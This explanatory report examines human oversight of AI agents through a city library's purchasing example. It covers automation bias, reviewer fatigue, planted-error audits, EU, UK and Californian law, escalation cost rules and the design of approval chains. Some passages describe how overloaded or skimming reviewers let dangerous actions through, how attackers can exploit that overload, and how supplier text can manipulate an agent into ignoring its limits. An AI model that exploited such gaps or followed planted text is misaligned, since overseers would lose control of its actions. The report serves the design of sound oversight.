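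In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". To judge an agent's proposal, a person needs to understand the task, follow what the agent has done and remain sceptical. When the agent does the work, the person practises less, follows less of it and gets used to agreeing. This leaves them least prepared for the rare, unfamiliar cases that most need human judgement.

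Mitchell and colleagues add that the damage could feed back into the software, because developers often train models on people's reactions to them. If tired reviewers approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, training may reward the model for producing more of them, leaving later reviewers with less to examine. They present this as a possibility and do not document a case of it.

The evidence cited for lost skill comes mainly from older forms of automation and general AI use, including a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Few researchers have followed people who supervise agents over months or years. The argument is plausible, but for agents it has less direct support than the effect of rare errors or the tendency to defer to the machine's account.

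Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, come closest to showing the process. In July and August 2025 they interviewed 17 developers with experience of using agents, 12 of them from the researchers' own company, Microsoft. One developer spent a long time working out how to make a very small change, such as to the size of a font, because an agent had written the code. The developer might have found a colleague's code just as hard to follow, so this shows unfamiliarity with the work more than loss of skill, but a reviewer who is that unfamiliar with the work will still miss things.

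The developers had found ways to avoid reading everything. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe four shortcuts:

- **Trusting the plan.** Developers review the agent's plan and assume that it did what the plan describes.
- **Trusting the tests.** If the code passes its automated tests, they take it to be correct.
- **Eyeballing.** They skim the changes, the agent's explanations or a summary, and look for anything odd.
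- **Trusting the agent on unfamiliar ground.** They defer to the agent when they do not know the programming language or library themselves.

The last shortcut is the most worrying, because people rely on the agent most where they are least able to correct it. One developer compared two agents' answers and felt safer when they matched. This check helps if the agents make different mistakes, but two agents that search the same out-of-date supplier list will give the same bad price.

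Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce more than anyone can read, not as laziness. The developers also reviewed more carefully when the stakes were higher. One let agents "run wild" on demonstrations, while another read and approved every line of serious software. Without automated tests, purchasing staff are left with the weaker checks of trusting the plan and skimming.

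### Experienced users interrupt more often

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to assess, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions partway through a long task. The best evidence for adaptation comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a study of Claude Code use published in February 2026, when manual approval was still the default.

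New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often while it was working, which suggests that experience didn't simply make them careless. People with about ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of its turns (a turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages), and more experienced people did so in about 9%.

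Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users check each action before it happens, so they have little reason to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. In the terms used earlier, users move from being in the loop to being on the loop as they gain experience.

The interruption rate does not show how many errors these users caught. Anthropic had a model classify the reasons for interruptions, and it attributed 32% to users supplying missing technical context or corrections and 17% to the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much. In some other cases, the user had received enough help to carry on alone. Users who approve nothing beforehand also have more occasions to interrupt, so the rate could rise from 5% to 9% even if they were no more alert than before.

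Stepping in late also works better for programmers than for many other reviewers. A developer can usually restore an earlier version of the code, but a purchasing officer who notices a mistake after the supplier has shipped the laptops has to negotiate a return. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* cites a comparison of ways to supervise agents that operate a computer, which found that the method affected how many problematic actions users encountered more than it affected users' ability to correct them.

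### Measuring the quality of review

The most direct way to measure this is to plant known errors and count how many the reviewers catch. Anthropic's experiment did this once per person. An office could do it continually, for example by inserting orders whose prices do not match the quotations. The office would need a reliable way to stop these orders if a reviewer approved them.

A catch rate based on only a few planted orders is imprecise. If an office plants 20 bad orders and reviewers catch 12, the measured rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%. With 200 planted orders and 120 caught, the range narrows to 53% to 67%. A team can collect that many results over a year, but one month's results for one employee are too few to be of much use. Planting orders also makes bad orders more common. If 1% of real orders are bad and the office adds four planted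 ones to every hundred, reviewers see about five times as many bad orders. This may make them more alert, which is welcome, but the measured rate then no longer describes an office without planted errors.

Researchers have tested whether planted cases improve detection, mostly with images, and the results are mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven changes that Wolfe and colleagues tried to reduce misses of rare targets. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets and telling people whether they had answered correctly helped, but it also increased false alarms. Neither forcing people to answer more slowly nor having two people search together helped. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases was no better than having two people screen for cancer.

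Time per decision is easier to record. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same, or that do not rise when the agent's work becomes more complex. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) go further in a working draft, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*. They propose that banks treat a claim that people approve an agent's actions as false if the approval logs show "reflexive acceptance". Neither proposal has been tested on people who approve agents' actions. A very short review time is a fair warning, since nobody can check a quotation in two seconds, but a longer one is little evidence of a careful check because the reviewer may have been doing something else.

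Edit and rejection rates have the same weakness as the 97% approval rate. If purchasing officers change 12% of an agent's orders in January and 4% in June, the agent may have improved or the officers may have stopped checking. Planted errors and a second, slower review of a sample of approved orders can help distinguish the two. Mitchell and colleagues also propose tracking how often reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise, which they describe as a new idea of their own.

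All these measures involve watching employees at work, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that managers could reuse the data to judge performance. That would also make the measures unreliable. For example, if a bonus depends on spending at least five minutes on each file, staff will leave files open for five minutes whether or not they are reading them.

### Changing what reviewers see, and when

Hossain and colleagues tested whether better evidence on the screen helps. They asked 80 unpaid volunteers to make 12 decisions each about email, documents and procurement. Each volunteer used one of four screens:

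| What the reviewer saw | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

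In the invoice example, the reviewer would learn from the consequence statement that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and was about to go to the auditor. The statement would not include a judgment on whether this broke the rules, but it would link to the underlying events so the reviewer could check.

Most of the improvement came from showing reviewers the evidence at all. The further gain from the consequence statement is uncertain. The adjusted estimate is a gain of 7.9 percentage points, but the data are consistent with anything from a gain of 19.7 points to a loss of 3.8. When a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 bad requests with the log and 7 of 30 with the statement.

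Better evidence also made reviewers slightly more likely to refuse good requests. This matters more when bad requests are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are bad and reviewers behave as they did in the experiment. If they saw the consequence statement instead of the short description, they would refuse about 31 more bad requests and about 580 more good ones. In practice, they would probably refuse fewer of both, because people become less suspicious when they rarely find anything wrong.

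A clearer screen does not always lead to better decisions. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed a review screen that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and tested it with 12 people. The participants found errors faster, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. An office that introduces a new review screen should therefore measure how many errors reviewers catch as well as how fast they work, and should not rely on staff saying they like it.

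Rotating the people who supervise agents is so far only a proposal. Mitchell and colleagues suggest moving reviewers between tasks, requiring breaks, and having staff regularly do the underlying work without AI to keep their skills. The low detection rate after 50 prompts is a good reason to try shorter sessions, but Anthropic did not test whether a break restores attention. A purchasing office could test this cheaply by planting errors before and after breaks.

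Reviewers can also record their own judgement before they see the AI's recommendation. A purchasing officer would look at the branch's inventory and the manager's reasons, write down that four laptops seem enough, and only then learn that the agent recommends six. This guards against anchoring and leaves a record of how often the officer and the agent disagree. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) that techniques which make people think for themselves can reduce over-reliance on AI advice. Mitchell and colleagues note that users may dislike such systems. Nobody appears to have tested judging first on a queue of agents' requests. The officer would also lose much of the time the agent was supposed to save, because she has to study the file without its help.

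## Which requests should go to a person?

A request should go to a person when the law requires it, or when the review is likely to prevent more loss than it costs. The legal duties mostly concern decisions about individuals, such as loans, benefits and medical treatment, so for most internal purchases and access requests, the organisation decides whether a person reviews them. It has to consider that each extra request leaves reviewers less time and attention for the others.

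### Decisions that the law reserves for people

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are when the automated decision is necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises it, and when the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. If the library were in the EU, Article 22 would not apply to its order for six laptops, because that is not a decision about a person. It would probably apply to an agent that refused a resident a disabled parking permit.

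The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), first interpreted the article in December 2023, according to Verfassungsblog (2023). The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, known in the case as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for her data. It gave her the score and a broad outline of the method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said the lenders made the actual decisions.

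In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that calculating a credit score was itself an automated decision if lenders drew "strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan in almost all cases. The judges reasoned that counting only the bank's final step as a decision would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA, the credit agency, would not have to explain the score because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

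A decision can therefore fall under Article 22 even if a person signs it off. On the day of the ruling, Hamburg's data protection commissioner compared credit agencies to AI systems that prepare decisions for someone else, according to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*. But the case involved two separate companies, so applying it to an agent and a clerk in the same office is an inference. The ruling also sets no rate at which a person must disagree with the software. Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, the reviewer must consider all the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the decision.

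Article 22 may change. The European Commission proposed amending it in a package called the Digital Omnibus, but an early draft from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop the amendment, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council announced an agreed position on the package on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). It still has to negotiate with the European Parliament, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

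The EU's AI Act approaches oversight from the design of the system. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These include systems that assess who is eligible for essential public benefits. The people overseeing a system must be able to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies
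- interpret its output correctly
- remain aware of automation bias
- disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely

For some systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for police and border authorities. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

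None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how organisations use them, such as in benefits or hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems in use before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

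The UK has loosened its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations may generally automate significant decisions about people if they inform those affected, let them comment on and contest the decision, and provide human intervention on request. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. These rules don't apply to decisions with "meaningful human involvement". When judging whether involvement is meaningful, the organisation must consider how far automated profiling determined the result. A clerk who accepts every recommendation without reading the file would probably not meet that standard.

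California is stricter about health insurance. Under its Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, an AI tool may approve treatment by itself, but only a licensed physician or other licensed professional may deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. That person must be competent in the clinical issues involved and must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

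These laws require a reviewer to have some combination of authority, competence and information, but none sets a maximum caseload or a minimum time per case. Naito points out that Article 14 assumes reviewers have the capacity to examine what they approve. An organisation has to provide that capacity, and should set aside time for the legally required reviews first. If the five purchasing officers also had to decide 40 permit refusals a day at 20 minutes each, the refusals would take 800 of their 1,800 minutes, leaving time for only 100 ordinary requests instead of 180.

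### When a review is worth its cost

For requests that the law leaves open, an organisation can compare the loss that a review is likely to prevent with its cost. Let p be the chance that a request is bad, L the loss if it passes, and d the chance that the reviewer catches it. Without a review, the expected loss is p × L. With a review, it falls to p × L × (1 − d), but the organisation also pays c, the cost of the reviewer's time and the delay. The review therefore pays when:

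p × L × d > c

Suppose 1% of laptop orders are bad, each bad order costs the library $2,000, and reviewers catch 80% of them. Each review then prevents an average loss of 0.01 × $2,000 × 0.8 = $16. If a review costs $10, the library gains $6 per order. But if reviewers catch only 13.6% of bad orders, as in Anthropic's experiment with programming commands, each review prevents an average loss of $2.72, and the library loses $7.28 per order.

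The size of loss that justifies a $10 review therefore depends heavily on the quality of the review. The table keeps p at 1% and takes its three lower detection rates from the experiments by Yan and Anthropic:

| Share of bad requests caught | Value of a review when L is $2,000 | Smallest loss that justifies a $10 review |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (assumed) | $16.00 | $1,250 |
| 59.6% (Yan, every action reviewed) | $11.92 | $1,678 |
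| 13.6% (Anthropic, all testers) | $2.72 | $7,353 |
| 5% (Anthropic, after 50 or more prompts) | $1.00 | $20,000 |

If reviewing these requests has a low value, that is a reason either to stop or to review them better. Raising detection from 13.6% to 80% would be worth $13.28 per order, or about $2,650 a day at 200 orders, which would pay for a good deal of extra review time or better on-screen information. Continuing the weak review is the worst choice because the library pays for it and gets little protection.

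The rule as it stands ignores good requests that reviewers refuse by mistake. If f is the share of good requests they refuse and R the cost of each wrong refusal, the review pays when:

p × L × d > c + (1 − p) × f × R

If reviewers refuse 5% of good orders and each refusal costs $100 in delay and rework, this adds $4.95 to the cost, bringing the total to $14.95, still just below the $16 benefit. At a refusal rate of 14%, about what Hossain and colleagues found with their most informative screen, the total would be about $24, more than the benefit. Sending a doubtful order back with a question does less damage than rejecting it outright, so R depends partly on the workflow.

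The expected loss can also be very hard to estimate. Suppose an office makes 5,000 payments a year, and a fraud in one of them would cost $500,000. If the chance of fraud per payment is one in 10,000, a review that catches 80% of frauds is worth $40 per payment. If the chance is one in 100,000, the same review is worth $4. The office would probably see no fraud in a given year at either rate, so it could not use that year's records to determine whether a $10 review is worthwhile. For very large losses, it is safer to require review based on the size of the loss than to wait for a good estimate of its probability. For smaller losses, the office can estimate the probability by checking a sample after the fact.

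When reviewers don't have time for every request whose review is worth more than it costs, they should rank requests by value per minute. A two-minute check of a supplier's changed bank details might prevent an average loss of $40, or $20 a minute. Reviewing the laptop order takes ten minutes and is worth $16, or $1.60 a minute.

The rule also leaves out deterrence. A manager may be less likely to submit a dishonest order if she knows that someone will read it, even if that person would probably miss the problem. L also has to include losses to people outside the organisation. A wrongly refused parking permit may cost the city nothing but keep a disabled resident at home.

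### Sorting requests into tiers

Nobody can estimate p, L and d for each of 200 requests a day. Organisations therefore sort requests into tiers, each with its own kind of review. *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, uses three tiers. Agents take low-risk, reversible actions on their own, notify a person when they take medium-risk actions, and need approval before taking high-risk or irreversible ones.

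For the library and the city that runs it, the tiers might look like this, with a fourth added for decisions that the law reserves for people:

| Tier | Example |
|---|---|
| The agent acts alone | Comparing laptop models and drafting an order |
| The agent acts and notifies someone | Ordering $80 of printer paper from the usual supplier, which accepts returns |
| The agent asks first | Ordering six laptops for $7,200, or paying into a new bank account |
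| A person decides | Refusing a resident's disabled parking permit |

Mistakes do less damage when they can be reversed. If the supplier takes back unopened paper, a mistaken order costs the library the return postage instead of the full price. But most actions can be reversed only for a limited time, so the "notify" tier works only if someone reads the notice before that time runs out.

The size of the loss is the easiest factor to write into a rule, since a purchasing system already records amounts. The estimates may be less reliable for new kinds of request. The library has no record of errors for a supplier it has never used, and the agent may not have been tested on similar cases. A new kind of request should therefore start in a higher tier and move down only after a run of checked examples. Reviewers may also be worse at spotting errors in unfamiliar requests, so these may need a specialist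 or more time.

Effects on outsiders justify a higher tier even when the amount is small. A branch manager who gets the wrong laptops will call to report the mistake, but a resident who gets a wrong letter from the city did not choose the agent and may not know how to complain. Losses to outsiders are therefore less likely to appear in the city's records. Some of these decisions also carry the legal duties described above.

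Which requests need a person's approval is still a matter of judgement. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* suggests a baseline in which agents may read data freely but need one person's approval for low-risk changes. Payments, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval, which may mean several reviewers. The three-tier scheme is less cautious and would let an agent make a low-risk, reversible change without approval. AWS sells software that enforces such tiers, and neither source reports how many errors they prevent.

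Both pages recommend showing reviewers the proposed action and its likely consequences, along with the agent's reasoning, its sources and what it has done so far. AWS warns that review without this context becomes a formality, which fits the results of Hossain and colleagues. If no reviewer responds in time, the request should go to someone else or fall back to a safe default, typically blocking the action. Blocking is sensible for a payment but less safe for a medical treatment or a benefit, because waiting can harm the applicant as much as a refusal. California's law accordingly treats a delay in care like a denial.

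### Why the type of action is not enough

The simplest tiers depend only on the type of action. For example, a person might approve all payments while agents change supplier records freely. The following requests show how badly that can work. The chances and losses are invented, and reviewers catch 80% of bad requests:

| Request | Type | Chance that it is bad | Loss | Value of a review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
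| Monthly electricity bill, usual account | Payment | 0.01% | $9,000 | $0.72 |
| First payment to a new supplier | Payment | 5% | $400 | $16.00 |
| Correction to a supplier's postcode | Record change | 1% | $20 | $0.16 |
| Change to a supplier's bank account | Record change | 2% | $9,000 | $144.00 |

Under this rule, a reviewer spends time on the electricity bill but never sees the change of bank account. The next payment to that supplier may then look routine, even though the money goes to a thief. Adding a $500 payment threshold would not help much, because the electricity bill would still go to a person and the $400 payment to an unknown supplier would now skip review.

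AWS recommends combining the type of action and the resource it affects with signals about the request, such as its frequency, time of day, source and any recent anomalies. One $400 order is unremarkable, but twelve in an afternoon come to $4,800 and may be one large purchase split to avoid approval. A change of bank details followed an hour later by an urgent invoice deserves more attention than either event alone. A rule could have stopped the invoice report that Hossain and colleagues describe only if it checked where the attachment came from.

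A language model could weigh such signals more flexibly than fixed rules, but an outsider may write text to mislead it, such as a supplier's note that describes a change of bank account as routine. AWS therefore advises that a model may suggest a tier, but fixed rules must check the suggestion and determine the final tier. This protects against manipulation, but any gaps in the rules remain, so somebody has to revise them as new cases appear.

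Standing approvals can remove routine requests from the queue. A person approves a pattern once, and later requests that match it go ahead without review. AWS recommends tying each approval to a specific command, resource or set of details, and making it possible to audit and withdraw. The library might allow up to $100 of printer paper a month from one supplier until the end of June. It should not allow "all office supplies", which could include a $900 chair. AWS calls such unlimited permissions wildcard grants and says nobody should issue them, because they remove an entire class of actions from human oversight. High-risk actions should either be ineligible for standing approval or have their approval reconfirmed at set intervals.

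With a standing approval, the reviewer makes a judgement once, when writing the rule, instead of for each request. They must consider what could go wrong with any request that fits the rule, which is harder than checking one order. The "don't ask again" button that many Claude Code users click can also create a standing approval, but people tend to click it in the middle of other work, when they want the prompts to stop.

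### A model in which more review lets more danger through

The cost rule treats d as fixed, but reviewers may catch fewer errors when overloaded, as Naito argues. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, published in June 2026, the independent researcher Emre Turan models how this would affect which requests to escalate. He concludes that sending every request to a person can be less safe than sending only some.

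Turan began with 125 actions that a programming agent might propose. He labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. He chose hard cases, including 54 ambiguous ones, such as installing a software package, and 23 disguised or hostile ones. Another 16 looked alarming, though 12 were harmless. An office's requests would normally include far more easy cases.

A piece of software, the guard, gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Fixed rules score the clear cases and a language model scores the rest. If the score is below a chosen threshold, the action goes ahead, and otherwise it goes to a reviewer. Lowering the threshold therefore sends more actions to the reviewer. Turan assigned a cost to each outcome:

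| Turan's label | Cost if the guard allows it | Cost if the guard escalates it |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 1 |
| Needs approval | 5 | 0 |
| Block | 50 | 1 |

With these penalties, allowing all 125 actions would give an average penalty of 14.5 points per action, and escalating them all would give about 0.6. The guard could therefore keep its average penalty lowest by escalating almost everything. To let no dangerous action through, it had to send nearly every safe action to the reviewer as well. A stronger language model improved the results only modestly.

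The answer depends on the 50-point penalty, which Turan chose rather than estimated from actual losses. The table also assumes that the reviewer stops every dangerous action, so d is 1. If reviewers caught only 13.6% of dangerous actions and each miss carried the same penalty as an automatic approval, escalating everything would lose about 13.1 points per action even without reviewer fatigue, which is barely better than allowing everything.

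Turan also asked how far reviewers would agree about which actions were risky. He used Fleiss' kappa, a measure that corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The three reviewers were a language model instructed to act as a cautious, a pragmatic and a strictly rule-following reviewer, so some disagreement was built into their instructions. One classed 87 actions as safe and another only 45. Their kappa was 0.52, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement, so they achieved about half the possible improvement on chance. This is a good reason for an office to have two or three of its own staff sort the same requests before it fixes its tiers, but it does not show how much those staff would differ.

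The main result comes from a separate simulation of fatigue. Turan assumes that a reviewer's reliability, r, depends on the number of requests reviewed so far, n, and on a capacity, C:

r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

With a capacity of 25, the simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 25 requests. Reliability then drops by two percentage points with each further request, to 80% at the 35th, 50% at the 50th and 20% at the 65th, where it stays. The reviewer never rests or recovers.

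A dangerous action can get through in two ways: the guard allows it, or the guard escalates it and the tired reviewer approves it. Raising the share of escalated actions reduces the first kind of failure but increases the second. The simulation gave these results:

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to escalate | Danger that gets through at that share | Danger that gets through if everything is escalated |
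|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At a capacity of 25, the safest policy sends 80 of the 125 actions to the reviewer. About 35 of the 83 dangerous actions then get through, compared with about 47 when all 125 go to the reviewer. Even this policy lets through far more than most organisations would accept, partly because the guard is poor at telling dangerous actions from safe ones in these difficult cases.

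The result depends on the assumed fatigue. If the simulated reviewer never tired, escalating every request would stop every dangerous action. Turan acknowledges this and calls for a study of real people to measure how their performance declines. He also assumes that the reviewer catches everything at first, which is much too optimistic compared with Anthropic's experiment, where testers approved most dangerous commands even early in a session.

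The order of the queue also matters, because in Turan's formula an extra request does harm only by delaying the ones behind it. If the riskiest requests always came first, escalating more requests could not let more dangerous ones through, because the additional requests would come at the end. The reviewer would still catch a fifth of the dangerous requests among those additions, but none if the guard allowed them automatically. An office that collects its requests each morning could put the risky ones at the top and get some of the benefit without leaving any out. The ordering is only as good as the risk scores, and it is harder to do when an agent needs an answer within minutes.

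Reviewer fatigue adds a cost that the earlier calculation left out. Suppose a reviewer with a capacity of 25 is about to examine the 35th request of the day, a laptop order with a 1% chance of losing $2,000, and 20 similar orders are waiting. At 80% reliability, the review is worth $16 and costs $10 before fatigue is counted. Under Turan's formula, it also lowers the reviewer's chance of catching a problem in each of the next 20 orders by two percentage points. Each of those orders has an expected loss of $20, so the fatigue adds 40 cents per order, or $8 in all. That brings the cost of the review to $18, which is more than the $16 it is worth, so the library would do better to approve this order without review.

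Attackers can also exploit overload, since a tired reviewer is more likely to approve a harmful request. In Turan's simulations, a policy that escalated fewer routine actions withstood such attacks for longer but did not prevent them. An organisation could plant errors in requests to look for its own safest escalation rate, provided it also counts the planted errors in requests that no person sees.

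## How can an agent be given a place in an approval chain?

An organisation can give an agent a place in an approval chain by creating an account for it, naming a person responsible for it, and setting limits that the agent cannot change. Separate software holds each action that needs approval until a person decides, and records what happened. The organisation can review less as good results accumulate, but a hundred orders without a mistake are weaker evidence that the agent is reliable than most managers would guess.

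### An account, an owner and limits

Suppose the city wants an agent to prepare the library's equipment orders. If the agent has its own account, an auditor can tell its orders from the branch manager's, and the city can block the agent without blocking her. Running the agent under her login would be the quickest way, but the city would lose both of these abilities.

An account name alone does not identify an agent, because a new model or tool can change the agent's behaviour while the name stays the same. In their draft for banks, Hsu and colleagues therefore define an agent by its whole deployment: the model and version, the harness and its settings, the tools, the credentials, the environment it runs in, the accountable owner, and the period when that combination was in use. An agent with read-only access to a test system poses a different risk from the same product with live credentials.

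The owner is a named employee who can change or stop the agent and who has to explain its mistakes. The company that sold the software cannot do this job, because the city decides what the agent may access. For the library's agent, the owner might be the city's purchasing manager. He also keeps the written statement of its delegated authority, which Hsu and colleagues express as:

S = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

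| Symbol | Meaning | The library's purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| T | How much the agent does by itself | It works through several steps, but a person approves every order |
| O | Where it may work | Equipment for library branches, from suppliers on the city's list |
| A⁺ | What it may do | Read the inventory and budget, compare prices, propose orders of up to $10,000 |
| A⁻ | What it may not do | Approve orders, pay invoices, add suppliers, change bank details |
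| C | What contains it | The purchasing system rejects any order from its account without a matching approval |

The last row matters most. If the limits are written only in the agent's instructions, the model may misread them, or text in a supplier's document may lead it to ignore them. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, propose a layer of software between the agent and its tools and data, so that the limits do not depend on the agent following its instructions. They have built a prototype of the main parts. AWS likewise recommends checking each action at a gateway before the agent can carry it out.

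Under Hsu and colleagues' scheme, the statement is false if the agent's credentials allow any action outside the permitted list, even one the agent has never tried. It is also false if a documented control is missing from the running system. The city can easily test for both by trying to change a supplier's bank account with the agent's credentials in a copy of the purchasing system.

### Separating the requester from the approver

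Using an agent can hide a breach of separation of duties. If the branch manager tells the agent to order laptops and then approves the order it drafts, she has approved her own request, although the system shows different accounts for the request and the approval. The record therefore has to include the person who started the work, and the software has to bar that person from approving it. The agent's owner is also a poor choice of approver, because every order he refuses would reflect badly on how he set up the agent.

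The city might use two agents, one to draft orders and one to check them against its purchasing policy. They need separate accounts, and the drafting agent must not be able to change the checking agent's instructions, use its credentials, or start a more lenient copy of it.

Requests between agents can also defeat the separation. The purchasing agent may not pay invoices, but if an accounts agent pays any invoice the purchasing agent asks it to, the purchasing agent can in effect pay them. Hsu and colleagues would list anything a second agent may do for the first as part of the first agent's authority. If a permissions template on a shared platform is too generous, every agent built from it gets the same excessive access, whether it requests or approves. Hsu and colleagues note that the bank BNY reports that 20,000 of its employees are building agents on one platform.

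Developers have to build these rules in. Cloudflare sells internet infrastructure and tools for building agents, and its documentation *Human-in-the-loop patterns* includes sample code for decisions that need several approvers. The code stops one person from approving twice, but it does not check whether an approver also made the request.

### How the work pauses and resumes

An approval can take days, and a program that simply waits may crash or restart in the meantime. The software therefore saves the work and continues from the saved point later. For the six laptops, the steps are:

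1. The agent proposes one exact action, an order for six laptops of a named model from a named supplier for $7,200.
2. Fixed rules check that the proposal is within the agent's limits.
3. The software saves the proposal and the work so far, then stops. Nothing goes to the supplier.
4. The head of the library service sees the proposal with its evidence and consequences.
5. He approves, edits or refuses it, and gives a reason.
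6. The software loads the saved work. It places the order if he approved it, or gives the agent his reason if he refused.

Cloudflare's main example is an expense claim. The program checks that the amount is above zero, reports that it is waiting, pauses for up to seven days, and processes the expense after someone approves it. According to Cloudflare, such a pause can last for months without the agent running.

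Cloudflare has another method for agents that write and run short programs. The developer marks certain actions as needing approval. When the agent's program reaches one of them, the software records the action and its details and stops the program. After approval, it runs the same program again from the beginning, but takes the results of completed actions from a log instead of repeating them. If the agent had reserved six laptops with the supplier before it reached the order, the replay would reuse that reservation rather than reserve six more. The replay also reuses old information, so a program that resumes on Friday still uses a price it looked up on Monday.

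The reviewer in Cloudflare's examples can approve or reject an order, but not edit it. A head of service who wants four laptops instead of six would have to reject the order, explain why and wait for a new one. Editing is faster, but the edited order then has to pass the fixed rules again, and the log has to keep both versions. If he raises the order from six laptops to eight, the $9,600 total is still within his limit, but he would be approving two laptops he requested himself, so a second person should approve any edit that increases the spending.

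Luo and Leon-Garcia use checkpoints to ask people for clarification as well as permission. An agent that asks whether the laptops need large screens may save the reviewer from refusing a finished order.

### When the reviewer is away

In Cloudflare's sample code, the program sends a reminder if a request is still waiting after four hours and passes it to a manager after 24 hours. After seven days, it reports an error and stops. The shorter introductory version leaves out the check for an expired request, so a developer who copies it should make sure that an unanswered request cannot lead to payment.

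The times are only examples, and they include nights and weekends, so a request made at five on a Friday afternoon would go to the manager on Saturday. The city would do better to count only working hours, and to have the request expire before the supplier's quotation does.

A deputy must have the authority to decide. If the head of service is on holiday and his deputy may approve only up to $5,000, the software should pass the $7,200 order to someone with a higher limit. It should not let the agent split the order to fit the deputy's limit. If no one suitable answers, the order lapses and the software notifies the branch manager, who can telephone someone.

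### Grouped requests and late changes

Grouping saves time if the requests are alike. The head of service could approve twenty replacement keyboards for different branches on one screen, with the total at the top. He needs to see each order and be able to remove one, and the total should count towards his approval limit. The software should set aside unusual requests before grouping the rest. Otherwise, he could miss one order from a supplier with a new bank account among nineteen from the usual supplier.

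After he approves, the supplier may raise the price, the model may go out of stock, or another branch may spend the rest of the budget. The approval should apply only to the exact order that he saw, and only once. Immediately before placing the order, the software compares the model, quantity, price, supplier and bank account with the approved version, and checks the budget again. If something differs, the order goes back to him.

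Small tolerances avoid pointless repeat approvals. The city might allow the price to fall by any amount or rise by up to 2% ($144 for this order), but it should allow no change to the bank account. Cloudflare's replay method partly helps because it saves the exact action and reruns the same program, but an unchanged order can still be a bad one if no budget is left.

### What the reviewer sees and what the log keeps

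The approval card in Cloudflare's sample code holds an amount, a one-line description and the requester's name, which would be too little for the laptops. The head of service needs:

- the exact order and its total cost
- who asked for it, and which limit or policy sent it to him
- the original quotation, inventory record and budget line, not only the agent's summary of them
- the alternatives the agent rejected, and any search that failed, such as a check for a city contract
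- what happens if he approves, and how long the city has to cancel or return the laptops
- what happens if he refuses or does nothing

The agent should report a failed search on a separate line. "No city contract found" and "contract database unavailable" lead to the same order, but only the second should prompt the reviewer to check by phone.

The log has a different reader, perhaps an auditor two years later who suspects that the city overpaid. AWS recommends recording the reviewer's identity, the reason and the time of each decision. Cloudflare's sample table has those fields, plus a request number and the decision itself, but the reason is optional. From these an auditor could establish who approved the laptops, but not whether he had any chance of noticing the cheaper contract. To reconstruct the decision, the auditor needs a fuller record:

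| What the auditor needs to establish | What the log must hold |
|---|---|
| Who wanted the purchase | The employee who started the work, and the agent's account |
| What produced the proposal | The model version, settings, tools, permissions and owner on that day |
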